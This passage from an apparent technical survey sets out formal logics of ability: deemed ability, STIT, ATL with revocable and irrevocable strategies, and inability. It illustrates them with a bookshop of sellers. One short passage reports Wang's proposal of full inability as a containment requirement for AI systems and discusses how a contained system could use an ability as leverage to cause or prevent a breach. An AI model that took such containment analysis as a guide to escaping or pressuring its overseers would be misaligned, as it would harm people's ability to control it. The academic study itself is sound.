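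Origin implies that an untested seller never counts as able. Every seller is therefore exactly one of able, untested or rejected, where "rejected" means neither able nor untested (¬CAN_G φ ∧ ¬UNTESTED_G φ). A rejected seller's ability must have been disconfirmed at some point. There has been some evidence about the seller, and if it was a confirmation, Lasting ability would have preserved the ability until now unless a disconfirmation had ended it.

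A monitor needs one more bit, a flag, for each group and goal. The flag changes from 0 to 1 at the first evidence of either kind and never changes back. The manager can then place a small test order with σ4 but not with σ2. Another reason to use a flag is that expiry by disconfirmation would put a reliable but idle seller in the same class as σ2.

### Goals that a small model cannot tell apart

In an earlier example, a seller got credit for first editions because Monday's model had too few states. Having too few states can also recreate the problem of the client who wanted two copies. Let p1 be "a copy from σ1 arrives" and p3 be "a copy from σ3 arrives". Suppose Monday's model has only two states, w0, where nothing arrives, and w1, where both copies arrive. The current state is w0, and the manager signs an approval of σ1 for p1.

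The set {w1} is now among the abilities the situation confirms for σ1. But p1 ∧ p3 is also true in exactly {w1}, so CONF_σ1 (p1 ∧ p3) is true, and σ1 counts as able to supply both copies alone. As in the earlier example, the conclusion still holds on Tuesday, even if Tuesday's model has more states.

The conclusion does not follow from the axioms. If we add a state w2 where only σ1's copy arrives, then p1 is true at both w1 and w2, but p1 ∧ p3 is true only at w1. The list can therefore contain {w1, w2} without containing {w1}.

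The repair is to include, for any two goals that are not logically equivalent, a state where one is true and the other false. If all the goals start in one class, and a state is added only when two non-equivalent goals are still in the same class, then each new state splits at least one class. So k goals need at most k − 1 states.

The list of goals should also include ⊤ and ⊥. If σ1's copy arrived in every state, p1 would be true in the same states as ⊤, so the rule that nobody brings about a tautology would prevent us from recording σ1's delivery. Ten goals plus ⊤ and ⊥ need at most eleven states, whereas a model with every combination of ten basic sentences has 1,024.

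Troquard's 2014 proof for individual agency builds models in a similar way. For each goal an agent does not bring about, it finds a state where that goal differs from the conjunction of goals the agent does bring about. It then combines these states into one model with a new current state. A modeller should also list the conjunctions of goals that a group achieves at the same time, because Agglomeration adds them to what the group brings about.

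A monitor that stores one bit per goal avoids this fault if it compares goals by logical equivalence. The fault can occur in models that someone builds by hand, for instance to show that a conclusion does not follow.

### A checklist for the modeller

The modeller has to add every disconfirming rule before searching for conflicts, because each new one may contradict an existing confirming rule.

1. **Clock.** Decide how much time one step represents. Then evaluate ⊥ S φ at an instant where φ is true but was false one step earlier. If the result is "true", the software's "since" includes the present, and the formulas here need its "previously" operator.
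2. **Goals.** List them with the name of the seller in each, add ⊤ and ⊥, and check that any hand-built model separates all those that are not equivalent.
3. **Entailments.** Add axioms for those hidden inside basic sentences, such as r → p, and extend each disconfirmation to the goals that entail the failed one.
4. **Silence.** Choose between no expiry, a flag and a disconfirmation.
5. **Clashes.** Take each rule that confirms with each rule that disconfirms, and ask whether both sets of conditions could be true of the same group and goal at one instant. If so, state which rule has priority.
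6. **Trial record.** Invent a short record with an approval on the day of a failure, two simultaneous deliveries, a failed plain order after a wrapped delivery, a long silence and a newcomer. Calculate who is able, untested or rejected on each day, and look for any result that the manager would not act on.

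## Ability as an available choice: STIT logics

STIT logics derive ability from the choices open to an agent. Unlike the earlier rules, they don't require a record of events, but the modeller has to know what the choices are. According to Herzig and colleagues, the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff held that any sentence about what an agent does can be put in the form "the agent sees to it that φ".

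### Moments, histories and choices

STIT logics use the tree of moments and histories described earlier. At every moment, each agent has a set of choices that obey three conditions:

- **Partition.** An agent's choices divide the histories through the moment into non-empty sets that don't overlap and leave nothing out. By choosing one set, the agent rules out all the histories in the others, but it has no say over which history within the set comes about.
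- **No choice between undivided histories.** If two histories stay together until some later moment, they belong to the same choice now.
- **Independence of agents.** Whatever choices the agents make, at least one history belongs to all of them.

Sergot (2021) quotes John Horty's explanation of independence, that "the choices of one agent cannot affect the choices available to another". This is a strong condition. Herzig and colleagues give the example of two people at a door too narrow for both. Each could walk through if the other stood still, but they can't do so together, so "walk through" can't be a choice for both of them, although "try to walk through" can.

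The same reasoning applies to σ2, which buys its books from σ3. If delivering a copy were one of σ2's choices, some history would have to combine it with σ3's refusal to sell. There is no such history, so the modeller has to describe σ2's choice as placing an order with σ3:

| | σ3 sells | σ3 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| σ2 orders a copy from σ3 | the client gets a copy | no copy |
| σ2 does nothing | no copy | no copy |

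Neither of σ2's choices guarantees that the client gets a copy, but the pair {σ2, σ3} can guarantee it, because a group's choices are the overlaps of its members' choices.

### Seeing to it, and being able to

Like the Ockhamist logic, STIT logics evaluate every sentence at a moment relative to a history. As before, ◇φ means that φ is true on some history through the moment. □φ means that φ is true on all of them, in which case φ is settled. There are two main operators for doing:

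- Chellas operator: [a cstit]φ is true at a moment m on a history h if φ is true at m on every history in the choice of a that contains h.
- Deliberative operator: [a dstit]φ is true at m on h if [a cstit]φ is true there and φ is false at m on at least one history through m.

Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* (1995) introduced the second operator, the deliberative one. Unlike the Chellas operator, it doesn't apply to what is already settled, such as the sunrise, and it obeys all four earlier principles of doing. But it still applies to more consequences than E does. Someone who deliberately sees to it that a letter is in the post also deliberately sees to it that the letter is in the post or in the fire, unless that was already settled.

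Ability is the possibility of seeing to it:

◇[a dstit]φ

This is true if φ is not settled and at least one of a's choices guarantees it. The second condition has the same form as Mark Brown's analysis, in which there is a cluster of states and φ holds at every state in it, with a's choices as the clusters. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, calls the version with the Chellas operator the Brown–Horty analysis.

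Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, treats "is able to see to it that" as a single operator with its own list of propositions, like the lists in Troquard's models. Here, the choices determine the list, which contains every set of histories that includes all the histories in some choice. The list is the same on every history through a moment, so what an agent is able to do now doesn't depend on what it goes on to do.

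### The seller's tree

Suppose σ1 has one copy of *Robinson Crusoe*. On Monday it either keeps the copy or sells it to a passing customer. If it keeps the copy, then on Tuesday it can deliver it to the client or leave it on the shelf. The client's order lapses on Wednesday, so there are three histories:

| History | Monday | Tuesday | From Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | keeps the copy | delivers it | the client has it |
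| h2 | keeps the copy | does not deliver | it is on the shelf |
| h3 | sells the copy | has nothing to deliver | the passing customer has it |

Let d be "the client has a copy from σ1". Fd means that d is true at some later moment, and Xd means that d is true at the next moment. Two Tuesdays are possible, one after keeping and one after selling.

| | Monday | Tuesday, copy kept | Tuesday, copy sold |
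|---|---|---|---|
| ◇Fd: delivery is possible | yes | yes | no |
| ◇[σ1 dstit]Fd: σ1 is able to ensure delivery | no | yes | no |
| ◇[σ1 dstit]X◇[σ1 dstit]Xd: σ1 is able to make itself able | yes | no | no |

On Monday, σ1 can keep the copy, which is the choice {h1, h2}, or sell it, which is {h3}. Keeping it doesn't guarantee delivery, because the client gets nothing on h2, and selling it rules delivery out. σ1 can't choose h1 alone on Monday, because h1 and h2 only divide on Tuesday. If σ1 keeps the copy, its choices on Tuesday are {h1} and {h2}, and choosing {h1} guarantees delivery.

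It seems odd to say that σ1 is unable on Monday to deliver eventually, since σ1 only has to keep the copy and then deliver it, which takes neither luck nor help. The formula gives this result because it covers one choice at a time. Strategic versions of STIT cover whole plans, which specify a choice for each moment the agent may reach.

In the sense of Brown's weaker operator, σ1 might deliver on Monday, but it can't yet ensure it.

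Adding a hundred successful or failed deliveries before Monday would not change the table, because the operators only concern the histories that pass through the present moment. If σ1 sells the copy, it has no ability to deliver on Tuesday, even though it has never failed.

This is specific ability, which *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) describes as a "moment-dependent" possibility of guaranteeing something through an available choice. While closed, σ3 may keep its deemed ability but has no STIT ability to deliver.

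### Luck and knowledge

Kenny's darts player has one choice, to throw, which contains some histories where the dart hits the bull and many more where it misses. Even on a history where it hits, the player does not see to it that the dart hits. A lucky hit therefore doesn't count as doing in STIT, so the principle "doing implies being able" can hold without implying that the player is able to hit the bull.

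STIT ability also avoids Kenny's objection about "or". Let s be "the copy is on σ1's shelf". By keeping the copy on Monday, σ1 ensures that d or s is true on Wednesday, but it can't yet ensure either one alone. An ordinary diamond that is true of "d or s" is also true of d or of s, so this example shows that ability defined with the Chellas operator doesn't behave like an ordinary diamond, contrary to what Herzig and colleagues say.

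Kenny's cards are a harder case. If the leftmost card is red, taking it guarantees a red card, so by the definition Kenny is able to pick a red card, even though he doesn't know which choice does it. Khaitovich calls this causal ability and contrasts it with epistemic ability, which requires the agent to know that what it does will guarantee the result. Jan Broersen expresses epistemic ability by adding a knowledge operator, so that it must be possible for the agent to know that it sees to it that φ. Horty and Eric Pacuit argue that the knowledge has to concern a type of action, such as "take the leftmost card", rather than one particular performance of it. Epistemic ability is more useful for the bookshop, because a client shouldn't count on getting the right book from a seller that has it in one of a thousand unlabelled boxes, even though one of the seller's choices would deliver it.

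### Choices compared with evidence

| | Deemed ability | STIT ability |
|---|---|---|
| Doing implies being able | yes, with the success rule | yes |
| An ability lasts until something disconfirms it | yes, by axiom | depends on the tree |
| Past successes matter | yes | no |
| Ability extends to consequences | only if the modeller adds this | yes, unless they are settled |
| Two agents can be able to bring about opposite results | yes | no |

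The last row follows from independence. If Ann had a choice guaranteeing that the light was on, and Bill had one guaranteeing that it was off at the same time, some history would belong to both choices, and in that history the light would be both on and off. In the logic of deemed ability, however, Ann and Bill can each have a record of success with the same switch.

The two logics also differ on when an agent has the ability that a success shows. Under Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the achievement stit, an agent achieves a present result if an earlier choice of the agent guaranteed it and the result could otherwise have been false. On h1, σ1 achieves d on Wednesday through its choice on Tuesday, so the delivery proves that σ1 was able to deliver on Tuesday. Under Troquard's success rule, the delivery confirms an ability from Wednesday onwards. But σ1 had only one copy and has nothing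 left to sell on Wednesday, so the delivery that confirms its deemed ability also ends its STIT ability.

### STIT with temporal operators

Suppose that σ1 may keep its copy indefinitely, and sell or deliver it on any day. The tree then has a new fork every day, so it is infinite. In *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, Boudou and Lorini (2018) use concurrent game structures, which can represent the same shop with three states: the copy is on the shelf, with the client, or with another customer. Keeping the copy leads from the first state back to itself.

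In place of a history, they use an endless sequence of states and joint actions. A group sees to it that φ, in the Chellas sense, if φ is true on every sequence that starts in the same state and in which the group's members take the same first action. The language also has "next", "until" and □. (Their "until" includes the present.)

In the three-state shop, σ1 is able to ensure delivery by the next day exactly when the copy is on the shelf. So the sentence "if σ1 is able, it remains able unless and until the copy leaves the shelf" is true on every sequence. It has the same form as Troquard's axiom of lasting ability, but here the manager can check it against the structure instead of assuming it.

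Boudou and Lorini also allow one joint action to have several possible next states, for instance if a fire may destroy the copy overnight. They prove that a sentence is satisfiable in these structures if and only if it is satisfiable in a tree with separate, successive moments. The main step replaces each state with the paths that lead to it. Two paths that end in the same state then count as different moments, and the result is a tree.

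Reasoning in this logic is much harder than in the core logic of deemed ability, where polynomial space is enough to decide satisfiability. If the language has operators for individual agents only, satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed may grow as fast as 2 raised to an exponential function of the sentence's length. If the language has operators for groups and there are more than two agents, no algorithm can decide satisfiability for every sentence.

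Proof systems for STIT without temporal operators are older. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, simplify one by Ming Xu. For two agents, they replace the independence axiom with an equivalent principle:

[a cstit][b cstit]φ → □φ, where a and b are different agents

This means that a can make b see to something only if it is settled anyway. Suppose a sees to it on history h that b sees to it that φ, and let h′ be any other history through the moment. By independence, some history h″ belongs both to a's choice on h and to b's choice on h′. Since h″ is in a's choice, b sees to it that φ on h″. Since h′ is in the same choice of b as h″, φ is true on h′. So φ is true on every history through the moment. A manager can't make σ1 deliver at the moment σ1 chooses, but can change the choices σ1 has later.

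Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, give a complete proof system for STIT with "next", "until" and an operator for what each agent ought to do. An interpreted system starts from a set of histories, each a sequence of numbered stages, and specifies which histories are still undivided at each stage. One axiom expresses the condition on undivided histories: if everyone's joint choice guarantees that φ is true next, then φ will be settled next. Another defines "until" one step at a time. (In their formal definition the awaited event comes first, although their explanation puts it second.)

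An interpreted system may leave out paths that a full tree includes. For example, it could contain only histories in which σ1 eventually parts with its copy, even though on each day σ1 is free to keep it for another day. It would then be settled that the copy eventually leaves the shelf. This is not settled in a full tree, which includes a history where σ1 keeps the copy every day. Rong and Ding note that the two kinds of model have different logics. Rong and Ding's logic is decidable, with a rough upper bound of doubly exponential space.

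They use ◇[a cstit]Xφ to approximate legal power. For example, if b offers to sell a phone, a has the power to accept, after which a ought to pay and b ought to hand over the phone. They acknowledge that using a single "next" is somewhat arbitrary, since a power may take two steps to have its effect.

### Control and attempt

To check a sentence against a model, a computer needs a finite description of the model, and STIT trees are typically infinite. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of ‘Seeing-to-it-that’*, generate the tree from a list of who controls what and who is trying to change what. Their basic sentences, called atoms, have three forms:

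- p: an ordinary fact, such as "the heating is on".
- cᵢα: agent i controls the atom α.
- tᵢα: agent i attempts to change whether α is true.

Since α can be any atom, control and attempts can be nested. For instance, c₁c₂p means that agent 1 controls whether agent 2 controls p, and c₁t₂p means that agent 1 controls whether agent 2 attempts to change p.

A state V is the set of atoms that are true. It has exactly one successor. Call an atom "changing" if some agent both controls it and attempts to change it. Then:

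1. Every changing atom switches from true to false or from false to true.
2. Every existing attempt to change a changing atom ends, because it has succeeded.
3. Every other atom stays as it is.

If two agents both control an atom and both attempt to change it, it switches only once. An attempt to change an atom that the agent does not control fails and continues.

In one of their examples, agent 1 controls the heating and can give agent 2 orders about the window, which agent 2 controls. The heating is off and the window is open. Agent 1 attempts to switch on the heating and to change agent 2's goal about the window. At the next step the heating is on and agent 2 is attempting to close the window. One step later, the window is closed.

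The successor rule produces only one line of time. Branches come from other attempts the agents could have made with the same facts and the same control. An agent's choice at a step is its attempts to change facts or control atoms that it controls. A group sees to it that φ at a step, in the Chellas sense, if φ is true on every line where everyone makes the same choices before that step and the group makes the same choices at that step. As before, the deliberative operator also requires that φ is not settled. "Next" and "henceforth" describe what happens along a line.

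Under this definition, trying to change what another agent attempts doesn't count as a choice. So agent 2 sees to it that the window closes, but agent 1, who gave the order, does not.

The paper also models Ulysses and the sirens. The sirens can make Ulysses attempt to reach their island, but he controls whether he gets there. He also controls whether he keeps that control. By having himself tied to the mast before the attempt begins, he gives it up and so deliberately sees to it that he stays on his ship.

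### σ3 takes away σ2's control

We can now model the closure that caused the trouble in the bookshop. Let d be "the client has a copy from σ2", and write 2 and 3 for σ2 and σ3. On Monday, the following atoms are true:

- c₂d: σ2 controls whether the client has a copy, because it can buy one from σ3.
- c₃c₂d: σ3 controls whether σ2 has this control, because it can stop supplying σ2.
- c₂t₂d and t₂t₂d: σ2 controls its own attempts to deliver, and is now deciding to start one.

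If σ3 also decides on Monday to stop trading, we add t₃c₂d. The successor rule gives these results:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **σ3 stays open** | | | |
| σ2 controls d | yes | yes | yes |
| σ2 attempts to change d | no | yes | no |
| The client has a copy | no | no | yes |
| **σ3 stops trading** | | | |
| σ2 controls d | yes | no | no |
| σ2 attempts to change d | no | yes | yes |
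| The client has a copy | no | no | no |

In both cases, σ2's decision on Monday leads to an attempt on Tuesday. If σ3 stays open, the attempt succeeds and ends. If σ3 stops trading, c₂d switches to false, and σ2 keeps trying without success. On Monday, when σ3 decides to stop, this sentence is true:

[σ3 dstit]X¬◇[σ2 dstit]Xd

That is, σ3 deliberately sees to it that on the next day σ2 is unable to bring it about that the client has a copy. The ability inside the sentence has to be deliberative because σ2 could have delivered on Monday, before losing control. In that case d would have been settled from Tuesday onwards, and σ2 would still count as seeing to d under the Chellas operator.

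σ2's control thus ends as soon as σ3 stops supplying it, whereas any deemed ability would have lasted until the apology.

In this model, Troquard's failed-attempt rule is correct as a claim about control. If an agent attempts to change an atom and the atom doesn't change, the agent didn't control it, because control and an attempt together always produce the change. But a result that follows an attempt doesn't prove control, since another agent may have caused it. An agent's control of an atom persists until someone with control over that control attempts to change it, which resembles the axiom of lasting ability.

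These conclusions depend on a simple model of action in which an agent with control always succeeds. Control also works in both directions, so a seller that can deliver a copy can also take it back. Whenever a fact changes from false to true, a single agent sees to that change. This means σ2 and σ3 can't jointly produce one delivery in one step, so we had to represent σ3's part as control over σ2's control.

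In return, the computer has far less to check. The length of an atom is the number of c's and t's in front of the fact it concerns. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin prove that, starting from a finite state, each step either reduces the total length of the true atoms or changes nothing, in which case nothing changes afterwards either. When σ3 stops trading, the total falls from 9 on Monday to 5 on Tuesday and stays there. The computer therefore needs to follow each line for only a limited number of steps to check a "henceforth" sentence.

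They also show that it has to consider only finitely many alternative attempts. Model checking, which means deciding whether a given sentence is true in a given model, is PSPACE-complete for sentences that don't mention control or attempts directly.

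## Ability as a winning strategy: alternating-time temporal logic

On Monday in the seller's tree, σ1 could not yet ensure delivery because that took two choices, first keeping the copy and then delivering it. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), σ1 already has this ability on Monday, because having an ability means having a strategy, which may cover any number of choices. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed ATL in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) for computer systems that interact with an environment they don't control. Designers of such systems need to know what a component can guarantee whatever everything else does.

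### Structures, strategies and operators

A concurrent game structure consists of:

- a finite number of players;
- a finite number of states, each with the basic sentences that are true there;
- at least one available move for each player in each state;
- a transition function, which gives exactly one next state for every combination of moves.

All players move at the same time. If at most one player has more than one available move in each state, the structure is turn-based. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which some combination of moves leads from each state to the next.

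A strategy for a player assigns a move to every finite sequence of states, so the move may depend on everything that has happened so far. A group's strategy consists of one strategy for each member. Its outcomes from a state are all the paths that can occur if the members follow it, whatever the other players do. For a group A, the three basic operators are:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ: A has a strategy such that φ is true at the next state of every outcome.
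- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ: A has a strategy such that φ is true at every state of every outcome.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ): A has a strategy such that every outcome reaches a state where ψ is true, and φ is true at every state before it.

Here "always" and "until" include the present. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fψ, read "A can achieve ψ eventually", is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(⊤ U ψ), so it is true if ψ is true now. Since the empty group has no moves, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every path". If Σ is the group of all players, ⟨⟨Σ⟩⟩ means "on some path".

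Every group can ensure a tautology, as with Brown's "can". The modeller can add the condition ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Fψ to exclude results that will happen anyway, much as STIT's deliberative operator excludes what is settled.

In ATL, each temporal operator must come directly after a group. A larger language, ATL*, drops this restriction, so it can express that σ1 has a strategy ensuring that either the orders eventually stop or σ1 delivers infinitely often. But checking whether a sentence holds in a structure is 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL*, while for ATL it takes time proportional to the size of the structure times the length of the sentence.

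Players in ATL also know the current state, so in ATL Kenny can pick a red card from a face-down pack. If players have only partial information, no algorithm can check every ATL sentence, although Alur and colleagues identify a special case where checking takes exponential time.

### One step at a time

The central principle of ATL, for our purposes, breaks a long-term ability into single steps:

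⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fψ ↔ ψ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fψ

A can ensure that ψ eventually holds if and only if ψ holds now or A can force a next state from which it can still ensure this. If A has a winning strategy and ψ does not hold yet, the strategy's first move forces such a state, because the rest of the strategy wins from whichever state comes next. Conversely, if A can force such a state, it can make the forcing move and then follow a winning strategy for the state it reaches.

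In the seller's tree, σ1 can deliver on Tuesday if it has kept the copy. It can keep the copy on Monday, so on Monday it is already able to ensure delivery on Tuesday.

The equivalence does not fully determine which states count as "able". Suppose a state leads only to itself and ψ is false there. Labelling this state "able" satisfies the equivalence, because the next state is the same one and has the same label, but ψ will never be true. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, quote a complete axiom system by Goranko and van Drimmelen that rules out this labelling. One of its axioms implies that A is able only in the smallest set of states that satisfies the equivalence. Similarly, on a timeline without a beginning, "always able" satisfied the update rule for deemed ability without any evidence.

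To find this smallest set, the checking algorithm starts with the states where ψ is true. It then adds every state from which A can force the next state to be in the set, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add. Each round is easy, but there may be many states. Recording only whether each of twenty sellers is open or closed already gives 1,048,576 states.

### Losing an ability by waiting

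Suppose σ1 has a copy and the client's order lapses unless σ1 delivers the copy today. Let d be "the client has a copy from σ1".

| State | σ1's moves | d | ⟨⟨σ1⟩⟩Fd |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | deliver (leads to "delivered") or wait (leads to "lapsed") | no | yes |
| delivered | stay | yes | yes |
| lapsed | stay | no | no |

The algorithm starts with "delivered", adds "open", and then stops because σ1 can't leave "lapsed". So σ1 loses the ability for good by waiting once, even though it has never tried and failed and nobody has interfered.

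If σ1 delivers, it is able to do so at every state along the way. More generally, suppose A follows a strategy that guarantees ψ eventually. At every state before ψ comes true, the rest of the strategy still guarantees ψ, so A is still able to achieve ψ, whatever the other players have done.

On other paths, the agent may or may not keep the ability. If waiting led back to "open", σ1 could wait for a year and still have it. An agent may also lose an ability after succeeding. If the client loses the book and σ1 has no other copy, σ1 can't make d true again.

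### Checking whether an ability persists

Troquard's axiom of lasting ability allows a deemed ability to end only with a disconfirmation. In ATL, a modeller can instead use the "release" operator to check whether an ability ends only with a particular event. "α R β" means that β is true up to and including the first state where α is true, or forever if α never is.

Write "can" for ⟨⟨σ1⟩⟩Fd, and let e be the event that supposedly ends this ability. Persistence is then the condition that, at every state of every path,

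can → (e R (can ∨ e))

The "∨ e" lets the ability end in the same state as the event, as it does with a disconfirmation. Release is not among the basic operators of ATL, but we can express the condition with "until":

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(can → ¬⟨⟨Σ⟩⟩(¬e U (¬can ∧ ¬e)))

On any path from a state where σ1 is able to one where it is unable, e occurs on the way or on arrival.

In the three-state example, the condition is true if e is "the order has lapsed" but false if e is "σ1 has tried to deliver and failed", because σ1 can go from "open" to "lapsed" without trying. The modeller can see from that path which event is missing.

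The logic of deemed ability has no test like the ATL check. If σ1 had a confirmed ability and only failed attempts could disconfirm it, σ1 would still count as able after the order lapsed. The axiom of lasting ability would remain true, because it concerns only what the manager records. The ATL check can expose an incomplete list of defeating events, but only if the structure is right.

In a railway example from Alur and colleagues, an agent gives up an ability through its own action. A train outside a gate may ask to enter, and a controller may grant, deny or delay the request. A train with a grant may enter or give up the grant. Whenever the train is outside without a grant, the controller can keep it out forever by refusing every request. Once the controller issues a grant, the train chooses the next move, so the controller can no longer guarantee that it stays out. The persistence condition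 is true when "can" is replaced with "the controller can keep the train out forever" and e with "the train has a grant". The controller regains the ability if the train gives up its grant.

Whether the train can guarantee that it will ever get in depends on what the modeller assumes about the controller. Without further assumptions it can't, because the controller may refuse forever. If we assume that a controller who faces a request infinitely often also grants one infinitely often, the train can get in by continuing to ask. A weaker assumption that applies only when a request stays pending without interruption is not enough, because each denial sends the train back to a state with no request.

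### When a strategy binds the agent

A seller who wants always to be able to deliver its only copy the next day can manage this by never delivering it. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2007), in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, discuss this oddity with a shared resource that an agent a can use only once. In state q1, agent a can wait, which leads back to q1, or take the resource, which leads to q2. From q2 the only move leads to q3, where a has no access and remains forever. Let p be "a controls the resource", which is true only in q2. At q1 this sentence is true in ATL:

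⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp

The formula means that agent a can ensure that it is always able to get the resource in the next step. The strategy that makes the formula true is to wait forever, because at every step a could have taken the resource instead. But an agent that follows this strategy never gets the resource.

The sentence is true because strategies in ATL are revocable. The first ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ selects the strategy of waiting, but the second lets a choose again from all its moves. Ågotnes and colleagues propose an alternative in which strategies are irrevocable. When a group adopts a strategy, we delete every move of its members that the strategy does not prescribe and evaluate the rest of the sentence in the reduced structure.

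On this reading the sentence is false at q1. If agent a commits to waiting, it can no longer take the resource. If it commits to taking the resource, a soon reaches q2 and then q3, from which it can't get the resource again.

After committing, a group has no choices left, so it is "able" to ensure a result in the next step only if that result is bound to happen. Persistence then becomes trivial for an agent committed to a winning strategy. If σ1 commits to delivering in the earlier example, it can no longer choose "wait", and it is able at every state that remains reachable.

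Memory makes no difference to what a group can achieve in ordinary ATL, but it does when strategies are irrevocable. The plan "wait today and take the resource tomorrow" requires two different moves in the same state, q1. An agent that can remember what it has done can commit to this plan, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp is true at q1. If strategies depend only on the current state, the formula is false there.

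Ågotnes and colleagues do not regard the ordinary reading as wrong. It fits a seller that intends to keep its copy but may change its mind. The irrevocable reading fits a seller that has signed a contract to keep it, or a machine whose program fixes its behaviour. Neither reading quite fits a contract that can expire. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) mentions a later generalisation by Laroussinie and Markey in which agents may keep an earlier strategy or drop it.

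### Being unable

A group may lack a strategy to achieve something even when the others have no strategy to prevent it. Suppose σ1 and σ3 each send the client a book and choose between two couriers at the same time. Let p be "both books arrive in one delivery", which is true exactly when they choose the same courier. σ1 can't guarantee p, because σ3 may choose the other courier. But σ3 can't prevent p either, because σ1 may choose the same one. For each choice by σ1, some choice by σ3 makes p false, but no single choice by σ3 makes p false whichever courier σ1 chooses.

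If σ3 chose second and knew which courier σ1 had used, it could prevent p. More generally, in any turn-based structure, either one side can guarantee the result or the other can prevent it.

Wang's logic of inability, mentioned earlier, has an operator for "unable to ensure". The operator is only an abbreviation for "not able to ensure", but it makes some patterns easier to see. A group that is unable to ensure a result is also unable to ensure anything stronger, so a seller that can't ensure that a copy arrives can't ensure that a gift-wrapped copy arrives. If all agents together are unable to ensure a result, that result is impossible.

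"Unable to ensure φ" still covers two quite different situations, since the group may or may not be able to ensure ¬φ. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, therefore distinguishes four cases:

| Can ensure φ | Can ensure ¬φ | Wang's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control | a dictator, where φ is any matter the dictator alone decides |
| yes | no | positive determination | one of several monitors that can each trigger a shutdown, where φ is "a shutdown occurs" |
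| no | yes | adverse determination | a board member with a veto, where φ is "the motion passes" |
| no | no | full inability | either seller in the courier example, where φ is p |

If a group has full control over φ, everyone else has full inability over φ, since otherwise the two sides could guarantee contradictory results. The converse fails in the courier example, where both sellers have full inability but neither has full control.

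If an agent has full inability with respect to two goals, it also has full inability with respect to any goal between them in strength. Suppose a seller has full inability with respect to "a wrapped first edition arrives" and "a copy arrives". If it could ensure that a first edition arrives, it could ensure that a copy does, which it cannot. If it could ensure that no first edition arrives, it could ensure that no wrapped one does, which it also cannot. So it has full inability with respect to "a first edition arrives".

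Wang suggests full inability as a requirement for containing AI systems, arguing that a system able to guarantee no breach could use that power as leverage. But full inability doesn't rule a result out. The two sellers may still happen to choose the same courier, and a breach could likewise occur even if the system couldn't force one.

"Not deemed able" differs from all of these conditions. A new seller counts as unable to deliver a copy and, if nobody has confirmed the opposite ability, as unable to ensure that no copy arrives. Both results come only from an empty record, even though together they look like full inability. The rule about stronger goals can also fail, as it did for the seller that counted as unable to deliver a copy but able to deliver a gift-wrapped one.

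Inability in ATL can also end without any confirmation, as soon as the state changes. Both of Wang's logics cover a single step, and Wang leaves changes in inability over time to future work, but ATL can already express some of them. If σ2 has no stock and depends on σ3, for instance, this sentence may be true:

¬⟨⟨σ2⟩⟩Fd₂ ∧ ⟨⟨σ2, σ3⟩⟩X⟨⟨σ2⟩⟩Fd₂

Here d₂ means "the client has a copy from σ2". σ2 can't ensure delivery alone, but σ2 and σ3 together can use a sale to give σ2 that ability by the next step. σ2 would then be able to ensure delivery before it had delivered anything.

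### ATL as a part of strategic STIT

Broersen and colleagues connect ATL, from computer science, with STIT, from philosophy, by translating every ATL sentence into Horty's strategic version of STIT. The main operator of this version, ◇ₛ[A scstit: φ], means that A has a strategy such that φ is true on every history the strategy permits. The translation replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with this operator. It also replaces each basic sentence p with □p, because in STIT a basic sentence may, at the same moment, be true on one history and false on another.

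They add to STIT two assumptions that ATL already makes. The first is that each history is a sequence of moments ordered like the natural numbers, and the second is that the choices of all agents together determine the next moment. The second assumption still allows for chance, which the modeller can represent by adding a player called "nature".

The models still differ in that an agent's choices never overlap in STIT, while in ATL two different moves may lead to the same state. In one example, agent a can limit the next state to u1 or u2, or else to u2 or u3. Agent b can force u2, or limit the next state to u1 or u3. Two combinations of choices lead to u2, so Broersen, Herzig and Troquard replace u2 with two copies, one for each combination, and a's choices no longer overlap. Doing this throughout the structure and unfolding it into a tree does not change the truth value of any ATL sentence.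 They then prove that an ATL sentence is satisfiable if and only if its translation is satisfiable in their version of STIT.

Under these assumptions, ATL is a fragment of strategic STIT, so both logics give the same answers about who has a winning strategy. In both, for example, σ1 is able on Monday to ensure delivery. With the translation, programs that check ATL sentences can also check this fragment of STIT.

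STIT can express things that ATL cannot. Whether σ1 is now seeing to a delivery depends on which history is unfolding, but an ATL sentence is true or false at a state, whatever happens next. This is one reason Broersen and colleagues doubt that STIT can be translated into ATL. Another is that STIT lets temporal operators nest freely, which would require at least ATL*. ATL is enough for a manager who only has to decide which sellers can fill an order, but also determining which seller brought about a delivery requires an operator for actual agency.

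## Granting and revoking actions in ATL

A concurrent game structure fixes each player's moves in each state, so a player can gain or lose a move only when the system enters a state where that player has different moves. If σ2 might later rent a warehouse and keep its own stock, the modeller needs one set of states with the warehouse and another without it. Each further change of this kind doubles the number of states again.

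In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) use formulas that change the structure. In one of their examples, two household robots look after Bob, who needs medicine from a stuck drawer. Robot 1 can't open the drawer alone, and robot 2 has no action for opening drawers. ATL with dynamic actions (ATL-D) can express "the robots could open it together if robot 2 had that action", which ordinary ATL cannot.

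### How the updates work

ATL-D adds three kinds of sentence to ATL:

- has(a, α): agent a has action α in the current state.
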